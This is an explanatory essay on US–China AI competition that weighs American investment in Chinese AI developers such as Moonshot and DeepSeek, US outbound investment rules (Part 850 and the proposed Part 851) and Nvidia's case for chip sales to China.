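# The Cold War Framing of US–China AI Competition and the Case For and Against Funding a Rival's AI Developers

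## The contest over AI and the ways money crosses the border

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence models. Many American officials and executives describe the two countries as being in a race and compare it to the Cold War. The US government has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. The Chinese government has also begun to limit American investment. Critics of the race framing think that cutting these ties could create the hostility that the US government fears. A central practical question is whether Americans should fund Chinese AI developers at all and, if so, in what form.

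Yang Zhilin founded the Beijing company Moonshot AI in 2023, after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its model Kimi K3 has open weights, so anyone may download the numbers it learned in training and run or alter the model on their own machines. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reported that K3 came close to the best models of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 after seeking one or two billion. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by October investors valued the company at around $50 billion, and that it was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027.

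Suppose that before the listing Moonshot offers an American fund one percent of the company for about $500 million. Moonshot would get money for chips and salaries, and the fund would get a share in its future value, plus whatever it learns as a shareholder. Customers, including some American ones, might also gain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were quietly adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets.

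As business, then, the deal looks fine. Somebody who believes that the two countries are in an arms race will judge it differently, because they see a stronger Moonshot as a harm in itself. Let *a* be what the deal adds to America's position and *b* what it adds to China's. A trader asks only whether *a* is above zero, while a strict believer in the race asks whether *a* is greater than *b*. Many people would subtract only a fraction of *b*, and some would add it, because they think a Chinese success (a cheap model, say, or a safer one) is good for Americans too. People who agree about the fraction can still disagree about the size of *b*. Moonshot raised far more in July than it had planned, so another fund's $500 million might change very little.

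The offer would face restrictions from both governments. Chinese regulators told Moonshot and StepFun, another model developer, to refuse American money unless the state approved it, according to Pakistan Today's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* explains that US rules from January 2025 restrict equity investments in Chinese companies that work on certain AI systems.

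### Arms races, the Cold War and dual use

In an arms race, each of two rivals adds weapons because the other does, and both can end up poorer but no safer. AI fits this only in part, since private companies build most of the models and sell them to ordinary customers. It is linked to weapons because it is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described 4Paradigm, a Chinese company whose products suit both. In 2020 it won a contract from the People's Liberation Army for software to support decisions and help humans and machines work as teams. Chinese policy encourages such overlap under the name "military-civil fusion".

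The Cold War framing describes AI competition as a contest between two hostile blocs in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This makes it broader than the idea of an arms race, since it covers trade, science and finance as well as weapons. Someone who holds this view subtracts all of *b* in the sum above.

Governments that want to hold back a rival can use two main kinds of rules. Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users, or require a licence to do so. Outbound investment rules place similar limits on the money that a country's investors put into companies abroad. A government can adopt either without accepting the whole Cold War framing, since it may simply not want to equip a particular army.

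### The two AI sectors

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese internet company Alibaba 11. The count comes from a hand-picked dataset, so it is a rough guide.

America's main strengths are chips and capital. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs the models) has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American company Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But neither country is self-sufficient, because the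 Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

Ownership of the hardware is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent it from cloud providers. Some of the capital behind American AI is foreign. The backers of Stargate, a data-centre venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, according to Stanford HAI.

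China's best-known specialist AI developers are DeepSeek (whose parent is a hedge fund), Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also build models. Most of the money is Chinese. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a DeepSeek round of nearly $16 billion that drew leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists investors shown in company registers: Tencent, the battery maker CATL, the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, a carmaker and a maker of household appliances.

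The state also works through government guidance funds. A public body sets a fund's target size, contributes 20 to 30 percent and seeks the rest from other investors, which Luong found are often state-owned companies and state-run banks. Luong also reported corruption and waste, including AI funds set up by some regions that had hardly any AI companies. The guidance funds make it hard to compare the two countries' spending. Quartz, citing the Stanford survey, reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that the Chinese figure leaves out a great deal of state money.

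China's strengths lie elsewhere. Its developers give away open-weight models near the frontier. It has many engineers and researchers, and it leads the world in AI papers, citations and patents. Its number of papers among the hundred most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. It also has the factories, and it accounts for 54 percent of new industrial robots worldwide. Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, is already profitable, which Fortune (2026) notes is unusual in that business. China is weaker in revenue from models. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of its six leading firms is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

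### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies, expecting many to fail and the gains from a few to cover the losses. Each fund it raises typically lasts about ten years and gets nearly all its money from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families. Limited partners can lose no more than they put in, and they leave the choice of companies to the general partners, who run the firm. General partners commonly take around 2 percent of the fund each year in fees and a fifth of the profits.

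A start-up sells new shares in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), and each round sets a new price. An investor who puts *I* dollars into a company worth *V* before the investment then owns *I*/(*V* + *I*) of it. Investing $500 million in Moonshot at $50 billion would therefore buy just under 1 percent. For DeepSeek's Series B, Yicai Global cites reports that the company raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a value of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), including the new money. On those figures, the new investors own about 17 percent of DeepSeek, which they hold through one partnership. No investor contributed more than Tencent's affiliates, which provided about 9.6 percent of the round and so own less than 2 percent of the company.

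A stake of that size carries few votes. A venture investor's control comes mostly from the contract, which can provide a board seat, regular financial reports and sometimes a veto over a sale of the company. Early investors are more likely to get such terms because they buy a larger share of a company that has fewer other offers. American investors mostly entered Chinese AI companies early. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University where Luong was an analyst, found that 91 percent of the American deals it could observe in Chinese AI between 2015 and 2021 were at venture stages.

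At those stages an investor also brings coaching, contacts and a well-known name, which CSET calls intangible benefits. Luong illustrates the value of a well-known name with Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. A state-backed venture firm from Zhuhai invested in it after Intel Capital did, and Luong attributes the second investment to the first. That is plausible, but one case can't rule out that the Zhuhai firm would have invested anyway.

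American money can also reach a Chinese start-up without any American choosing it. Venture capital has supported Chinese technology for two decades, and much of it came from American pensions and endowments, according to The Edge Singapore. A pension fund that is a limited partner in a Chinese-run fund sees the fund's reports but has no say over which companies get the money. The start-up gets American dollars and advice from a Chinese general partner. One of Moonshot's backers, HSG, used to be Sequoia Capital China, the Chinese arm of a Californian firm, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

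### The other channels

An acquisition gives the buyer the company's staff, code and control over its future. The sellers get cash, and the country where the company developed may lose it. In late 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots and a Singapore registration, for $2 billion. Beijing opened an investigation into possible illegal foreign investment and technology exports. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* traces the new Chinese limits on American capital to that deal.

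Listed shares are the most distant form of ownership. The company receives money only when it sells new shares, in its first public offering or later. Anyone who buys on the exchange afterwards pays the previous owner. The company still benefits indirectly, because a high share price lets it raise more from each new share and pay engineers in stock. The shareholder gets published accounts and a vote, which rarely affects the outcome. According to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), the US Treasury's proposed investment rule of October 2026 would not cover stock purchases.

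Beijing has been stricter about where companies are incorporated. Many Chinese companies used to incorporate overseas so that foreigners could buy shares, but Moonshot had to move its incorporation to China before it could file for its listing. Shares in private companies can also be traded through secondary sales, in which an existing holder sells to a new one. These sales bring the company no money, yet ByteDance now needs official approval before Americans can buy its shares this way, according to Quartz (2026). That suggests Beijing cares about who owns the company, not only where its funding comes from.

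With chips and cloud services, money flows the other way, as Chinese developers pay American companies for compute. An American chip seller gets revenue and some idea of what its customer is building, but once it has shipped a chip, it can do little except refuse to sell more. A cloud provider keeps the hardware and can cut a customer off at any time. How much compute Chinese companies rent is unknown. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. Cloud deals can also send money to China. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi in return for a share of the revenue, which would bring it income from American customers without anyone buying a stake in the company.

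Joint research involves no ownership and often little money. Each side gets the other's ideas, and collaborators pick up know-how that is never published. Luong found that about half of the English-language papers from several leading Chinese technology companies over five years had foreign co-authors. That share would be lower if the data properly covered papers in Chinese.

A grant for safety work might pay a Chinese university to study how to test models for dangerous behaviour. The grant covers salaries and compute. The funder gets no shares or profit, but it can choose the topic, ask for reports and require publication. If the work prevents accidents, both countries benefit, so such a grant can be justified even when an equity stake is not. The usual worries are that the money frees the recipient's own budget for other things, or that a method for making models more reliable also makes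 them more useful to an army.

### Five positions

Five positions on these flows have shaped the debate.

- Supporters of denial want to keep capital, chips and know-how from China, because they think each of these can speed up its military as well as its companies.
- Supporters of dependence want to keep selling China American technology, so that its developers go on building on products that American companies control.
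- Beijing's own position is that American shareholders in important AI companies are a security risk, and that the state should decide when to admit them.
- Opponents of the race framing hold that talk of a race is itself a danger, since it pushes both countries to hurry and to distrust each other.
- Supporters of shared stakes argue that trade and cross-ownership give each country something to lose from conflict and something to gain from the other's safe success.

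## The case for cutting off American capital, and the US rules that follow from it

Supporters of cutting off American capital point out that a developer can use money to get almost anything it lacks. An American fund may intend its $500 million for a chatbot, but Moonshot could spend it on engineers, rented compute or another product that an army might buy. In a story that ABC News carried, Craig Singleton, a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can".

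The US Treasury has put more weight on the intangible benefits that come with American investment than on the money itself. The executive order behind the US rules lists these benefits as prestige, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. The law firm Davis Polk (2024) read the draft rules as aimed largely at these benefits rather than at capital alone. That makes sense because China saves a great deal and invests abroad, so it is unlikely to be short of money, while investors who have already built several large technology companies are scarcer.

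Singleton's argument and Treasury's lead to different rules. If money itself helps an army develop faster, the government should also stop passive investments, such as a pension fund's purchase of newly issued shares. If most of the help comes from an investor's advice and famous name, the government can allow passive investments because they are fairly harmless. The US rules mostly follow the second view, because they exempt most purchases of listed shares.

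In February 2024 the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee set up in 2023, published an investigation of five venture investors: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. It found that they had invested more than $3 billion in Chinese companies in critical technologies, including about $1.9 billion in AI companies. According to the committee, some of the recipients supported China's military or the surveillance of Uyghurs. Part of the committee's objection is that Americans should not profit from such work, a moral argument that would apply even if the companies could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

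The committee and its allies also think the older policy was incoherent. Since 2022 the US government has kept the best AI chips from Chinese developers, yet until 2025 it let Americans finance those developers, and even the Chinese companies trying to make replacement chips. This argument has some merit, but less than it seems to. If a lack of chips is what holds a developer back and the controls work, more money does little for it, because nobody will sell it the chips. A ban on investment therefore helps the United States most where the chip controls are weakest, because developers could otherwise spend the money on smuggled chips or on compute rented abroad.

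Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a principle meant to limit these restrictions, under the slogan "small yard, high fence". The government would strictly guard a few technologies closely linked to military power and leave the rest of the trade with China open. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Sullivan said the measures covered "a narrow slice of technology" and denied that they were a blockade.

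### Whether civilian money reaches the army

The security argument depends on a link between an ordinary investment in a company and a military capability. A sceptic can ask for evidence that the Chinese military got something useful from the company, that American money helped the company make it, and that the military had no equally good supplier without American funding.

4Paradigm meets the first condition better than most because it had a 2020 contract for army software. The timing also fits, since Sequoia Capital China invested early, years before the contract. 4Paradigm's main business was software that lets companies build predictive models without many specialists, and money that improved this product probably improved what the army later bought. But nobody has shown that the army would have lacked such software without Sequoia's investment. The army buys software from many companies,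 and 4Paradigm also had Chinese backers.

7Invensun, a Beijing company, makes eye-tracking devices that let a virtual-reality headset follow the wearer's gaze. A device that checks where a trainee pilot is looking needs much the same sensors and software, so an investment in the headset business would also improve what the company could offer an air force, even if none of the money went into a military product. This is the best general argument that civilian money helps armies, but it is nearly impossible to refute and also applies to cameras, batteries and lorries. A potential military use is much weaker evidence than a signed contract, and a policy that treats the two alike will cover a great many companies.

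Some Chinese AI companies have sold to the army, some have sold surveillance systems to the police, and others sell shopping assistants. Supporters of denial argue against blacklisting only the companies with known military customers, because a blacklist comes too late. In March 2023, the US Commerce Department put 4Paradigm on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. That was more than two years after the army contract and long after the first venture rounds. A start-up raising its first money has no military record to find. Part of China's military procurement is also secret, so finding no military contracts is only weak evidence that a company has none.

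That reply seems to justify acting before there is proof against a particular company, but it leaves open how wide a group to act against. US rules have defined that group in two quite different ways.

### From an executive order to a statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. It declared a national emergency over countries that exploit American investment to develop technologies for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber purposes. It named China (with Hong Kong and Macau) as the only "country of concern" and covered three fields: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The order restricted nothing by itself but told the Treasury to write the rules. The Treasury issued them in October 2024 as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. Lawyers call them Part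 850, after their place in the federal code.

The next president can revoke an executive order, but Congress gave the investment restrictions a firmer legal basis on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of the annual defence law. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) credits the Select Committee with initiating the act. Congress's reasons were broader than Sullivan's and included surveillance and human rights abuses as well as China's military modernisation.

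The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. It also adds two fields, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and lets Treasury add more. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act requires Treasury to set up a confidential process for investors to ask whether a deal would be illegal. The firm says it also lets the president impose sanctions on certain foreign persons who knowingly do significant work in China's defence or surveillance sectors. The law firm Steptoe notes that Treasury has 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations, and that Part 850 stays in force in the meantime.

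### How the current rule works

Under Part 850, investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is unrestricted, notifiable or prohibited, without applying for permission. Treasury can penalize them if they get it wrong, and they cannot plead ignorance of facts they could have discovered through a reasonable inquiry.

The rule binds "US persons": citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also report notifiable deals by foreign companies it controls and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. An American who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor, and so must recuse themselves from the decision.

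Covered deals include buying shares in a private company, lending on terms that resemble ownership, entering a joint venture and building a new business in China. They also include becoming a limited partner in a foreign fund, if the American investor knows the fund will probably invest in the listed fields and it then does.

The target must be a "covered foreign person". The simplest case is a company that does the listed kind of work and has its headquarters, main place of business or registration in China. A company registered elsewhere also counts if Chinese persons together own at least half of it. A parent company counts if such businesses account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending, so a developer can't escape the rule by putting a holding company on top.

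For AI, the rule then depends on what the developer's system is for and how much computation went into training it. The investment is illegal if the system is designed exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if the developer intends such a use. It is also illegal if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^24 when the data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. An otherwise legal investment must be reported to Treasury if training took more than 10^23 operations, or if the developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots. It must also be reported if the system is designed partly for military use but the developer doesn't intend to use it that way. An investment that meets none of these conditions doesn't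 have to be reported.

A notifiable deal becomes illegal when the target is on certain American blacklists, among them the Entity List.

Treasury is worried about active investors, so the rules exempt some passive investments. Americans may buy listed shares, and limited partners may commit up to $2 million to a foreign fund. They may commit more if they get a binding promise that the fund will keep their money out of covered deals. A pension fund that puts $50 million into a Chinese-run fund, for example, needs that promise in writing. Investors lose these exceptions if they get more than a small shareholder's usual protections, such as a board seat. Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest after consulting the Commerce and State Departments, according to its page on the programme.

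Treasury received about 100 notifications from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individual entrepreneurs in the first 21 months, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That number could mean that Americans had mostly stopped investing in Chinese AI and chips, that they had moved to deals outside the rule, or that some of them did not report.

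### What the proposal of October 2026 would change

Treasury published its proposal for a new Part 851 on 22 October 2026, and comments close on 7 December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim is to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

The biggest change for AI would be a flat ban. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer invest in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, not just for machines cleverer than people. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles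 and drones. The proposal would drop the tests of purpose and computation.

| The Chinese developer's system | Part 850, in force | Part 851, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| More than 10^25 operations in training (10^24 for mainly biological data) | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 operations, below the limits for a ban | Notify | Prohibited |
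| Intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots, with less computation | Notify | Prohibited |
| A small commercial model with none of these features | Free | Prohibited |

Rhodium Group explains the change by the speed of the technology: no single benchmark can pick out the advanced models for long. DeepSeek illustrates the problem well. It reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, so

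6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training V3 took a third of the computation that would trigger a ban. A month after its release, V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it alarmed American investors, but the computation test would only have required an American shareholder to fill in a form.

Treasury's proposal would also treat a company as Chinese if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management, through votes, by contract "or otherwise". It would define a company's main place of business to include the place where it does most of its work, whatever address it gives as its headquarters. Rhodium Group links both changes to Treasury's difficulty in justifying its review of an American venture firm's investment in Manus, a start-up registered in Singapore. Under the management test, a start-up in London whose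 managing founder is a Chinese citizen might count as Chinese, even if British investors own most of the shares.

The rules also use the Pentagon's "1260H list" of companies that it considers part of, or helpful to, China's military. A deal that would otherwise need only a notification becomes illegal if the target or one of its affiliates is on the list. This matters for makers of ordinary chips and some data-centre parts, whose deals would otherwise mostly need only a notification, but it adds nothing for AI developers, since the flat ban already covers them. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent and CATL, which both later invested in DeepSeek.

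Americans in senior jobs at foreign companies currently need only stay out of decisions on prohibited deals. Part 851 would also require them to notify Treasury themselves of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Today, a Singapore fund buying into a Chinese maker of older chips can leave an American partner in charge of the deal. Under the new rule, that partner would have to report the fund's business to the US government, and the fund might prefer to give the job to someone else.

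The proposal covers more than AI. It would ban investments in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and in optical parts for data centres. It would also ban investments in much of biotechnology, including many kinds of drug development.

Purchases of listed shares would stay legal, so an American fund that could not join Moonshot's private rounds could still buy its shares in Hong Kong once they trade. This exception fits a concern about advice and contacts better than one about capital, since Moonshot still gains from a higher share price. ABC News reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. A threshold that low would exempt very few venture deals. Part 850 has no such general threshold, though it uses the same figure when adding up what a parent company earns from its Chinese businesses.

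### One deal under both rules

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private AI company in Hangzhou. The company sells customer-service software, and its largest model took 5 × 10^23 operations to train, somewhat more than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020.

Part 850 applies because the fund is a US person, the company is headquartered in China, and buying private shares is a covered transaction. The company's model used five times the training compute that triggers notification, but it would have needed twenty times more to reach the threshold for a ban. Even if the training data were mainly biological, the model would be at half of the lower threshold that applies to such models. The fund must still find out whether the company intends any military or surveillance use and whether it is on a blacklist. If neither is true, the fund can complete the purchase and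 take a board seat without Treasury's approval, but it must notify Treasury within 30 days of closing.

Two years later the company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and raises money again. The fund can keep its old shares but may not buy new ones. The rule cuts off American money at about the point where the company becomes important, after the fund has given most of its early help.

Part 851 would make the first purchase illegal regardless of computation or customers. The fund could invest only if it received a national-interest exemption or waited for the company to list its shares. Under the proposal, Part 850 would continue to govern transactions made while it was in force, so the purchase would still be legal in January 2027 with a notification, but not after Part 851 takes effect.

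### Enforcement

The law firm Cooley reported in *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) that Treasury was pursuing possible violations by May 2025. The first penalty came in July 2026, and Treasury announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

Treasury's notice, *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), describes a very small deal. Amidi is the American parent of Plug and Play, a start-up investor. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controls invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi failed to notify Treasury, which found the deal through its own market monitoring.

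The fine was more than twice the investment. Treasury can charge that much because the maximum is the larger of a fixed sum and twice the value of the deal. US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* set the fixed sum at $377,700 for 2025, and Amidi paid a little over half of that. Such a fine wipes out any likely profit for a small investor. For the $20 million stake above, the maximum would be $40 million.

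The offence was failing to file a form, and Amidi's fund could have made the same investment lawfully. The case is therefore evidence that Treasury watches even small deals made through foreign subsidiaries, but it can't be used to estimate how much prohibited money still gets through. Treasury has not yet announced a penalty for a prohibited investment.

### Objections and replies

Many objections to the proposal are about its breadth. A ban on investing in any Chinese company that develops AI would cover makers of warehouse robots and crop-monitoring drones as well as developers of frontier models, and soon almost every technology start-up may develop some AI. The "small yard" of restricted technologies that Sullivan described would then include most of the Chinese technology sector. Rhodium Group describes the proposal as both a larger yard and a higher fence, and finds it surprising from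 an administration that has otherwise been relaxed about technology controls.

Defenders of the flat ban can answer that the narrower test failed, as the DeepSeek figures suggest, and that a developer can easily change its stated intentions after the money arrives. A flat ban is also harder to evade and simpler to apply. These are good reasons to abandon the limit of 10^25 operations, but weaker reasons to abandon every limit. Treasury could instead have banned investment above 10^23 operations, lowered that figure as training became more efficient, and asked for notifications below it. That rule would have stopped the Hangzhou deal without banning investment in makers of crop drones.

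The rules may be this broad because their aim has changed. When Treasury announced the Amidi penalty, Bessent spoke of national security but also of measures that "preserve America's technological leadership". Keeping Chinese companies behind is a different goal from keeping better software out of the Chinese army's hands, and it is much closer to the Cold War framing. It also makes a ban on investment in all Chinese AI easier to defend, since almost any successful Chinese AI company reduces America's lead a little, while few of them supply the army.

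Compliance is expensive too. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that investors will need "more substantial compliance programs". Law firms sell these programs, so his claim should be discounted somewhat, but the burden is real. An investor must trace who can direct a company "by contract, or otherwise", and the contracts are not always public. Defenders of the rules can reply that the flat ban removes the hardest questions about computation and intended use, and that the confidential process in the COINS Act should let an investor ask before risking a fine. Both measures help American funds more with obvious cases in Beijing or Hangzhou than with a company in London or the Cayman Islands, where the investor must first find out whether the company counts as Chinese.

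The objection that goes deepest is that other investors will take the Americans' place. Say that a ban keeps *I* dollars from a Chinese developer, that other investors replace a share *r* of it, and that the American investor's help would have been worth *h* more than the replacement's. The developer then loses

(1 − *r*) × *I* + *h*.

If others replace nine-tenths of the $20 million in the Hangzhou deal, the developer is $2 million short and loses the extra help. The American fund gives up all its profit and whatever it would have learned as a shareholder. If *r* is close to one, the case for the ban depends almost entirely on *h*.

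One of the two ways supporters can lower *r* is to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules. Rhodium Group expects the administration to press its trading partners to do so, using its trade deals as leverage, partly because Treasury is concerned that European drug companies could keep buying Chinese discoveries while American companies could not. Part 850 already gives other governments a small incentive, since Treasury may exempt deals involving countries whose own controls address similar risks. But agreements with Europe or Japan can't stop Tencent or the Chinese state from investing, and DeepSeek's latest money came largely from investors like these.

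The other way is to target companies that have few alternatives. Famous developers with large Chinese backers have an *r* near one. For an unknown start-up that needs its first few million and somebody to vouch for it, *r* is probably lower and *h* higher, which is an argument for covering early deals, as Part 851 does. At that stage, though, nobody can tell whether the company will end up selling to the military, selling to retailers, or finding no customers at all.

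## The case for keeping China dependent on American technology

If Chinese companies can replace most of what Americans withhold, even someone who believes the two countries are in an AI race might decide that Americans should keep selling to China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued this for years. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that America "must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology. He also wants Americans to get the best chips first, and more of them than anyone else. He accepts the rivalry but disagrees with those who would withhold technology from China about how to win it.

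A chip sale to China strengthens both countries' positions. Supporters of denying China chips worry that the chips will train Chinese models. Huang thinks they overestimate this benefit to China and forget that the sale also takes business from Huawei. If he is right, even someone who sees AI as a strict race between the two countries should approve of the sale.

The Trump administration has used the same argument. In July 2025, after it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weakened chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, argued that the sales would stop Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself and using the income to expand abroad. Congress is less convinced, and according to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia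 return could deepen US rift* (2026), the incoming Democratic-led Congress is likely to tighten the chip rules while the White House tries to steady relations with Beijing.

Supporters argue that selling American technology to China funds American research, ties Chinese programmers to American products, deprives Chinese chipmakers of customers, and lets the US government threaten to cut off supply later.

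### Revenue and research

Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research and development in the year to January 2025. At that rate, winning the whole Chinese market would pay for about $5 billion of research and development.

Nvidia's actual sales in China have been much smaller. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre sales to China in the third quarter, which would pay for about $240 million of research. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that Nvidia was already earning some $60 billion a quarter in April.

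Huang also told Patel that demand for AI hardware exceeds what the whole industry can supply. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold to a Chinese buyer is one that an American buyer would otherwise have bought, so the sale adds little or nothing to Nvidia's research budget. This matters less for older chips, which partly come from different production lines. Huang expects every shortage to end within two or three years, and the revenue argument is weak until that happens but stronger afterwards.

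### Why developers might stay

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform the company has built over two decades. Code tuned for CUDA needs a lot of work before it runs well on another maker's chip. Huang says several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, so programs written for CUDA can run almost anywhere, and each new one makes the chips more useful to the next buyer. He estimates that half of the world's AI developers are in China and thinks it would be foolish to let them get used to something else.

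Open-weight models extend the argument to other countries. If Chinese developers start tuning their free models for Huawei's chips, the models will work best on Huawei hardware, and a company in India or Kenya that downloads one may buy that hardware. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

Patel doubted that this kind of lock-in is strong. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years but Chinese carmakers and phone makers still overtook them. Huang replied that "we are not a car," arguing that a driver can change brands overnight, while computing platforms such as x86, the chip design behind most personal computers, have kept their users for decades.

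Huang is probably right about small developers and Patel about large ones. Moving to another chip mostly takes engineers' time, which a university laboratory can't spare but a company like Alibaba can. Patel noted that five big cloud companies provide 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and have the staff to write their own low-level code. Lock-in is therefore probably weakest among the frontier developers that worry the US government most.

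Political risk matters as well. Let *S* be what it costs a Chinese developer to move to Chinese chips and *g* whatever it gains by moving, such as subsidies or official approval. Let *p* be the chance that the US government cuts off its supply and *L* what it would lose if that happened before it had moved. The developer has reason to stay only while

*S* > *g* + *p* × *L*.

Suppose moving off American technology would cost a Chinese developer $100 million, a sudden cut-off would cost it $1 billion, and there are no subsidies. The developer should stay if it puts the chance of a cut-off at 5 percent, but leave if it puts the chance at 15 percent. Chinese developers have good reason to choose the higher figure. Fortune (2025) recounts that the US government restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, Nvidia then designed a weaker one that met the new limits, and the Trump administration intervened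 again in April 2025.

### Taking customers from Huawei

Huang's evidence that the restrictions help Chinese chipmakers is mostly about timing. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and he told Patel that Huawei had just had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies had gone public. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who agree that tighter rules could prompt more innovation in China. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with its own reasons to discourage restrictions.

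But Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so Huawei might have grown quickly anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that China will build its own chips whatever Americans do. He says this will take many years, and that selling China chips gives it "a big boost during that time".

The strength of Huang's argument depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing power. The argument works badly if Huawei can supply only 30. Nvidia could sell them the other 70, but Huawei would still sell all of its 30, though it might lose some investors who would have paid for its next factory. China would have more than three times as much compute as it would have had without Nvidia. The argument works well if Huawei can supply all 100, because Nvidia's 70 units then replace 70 of Huawei's and China's total stays the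 same.

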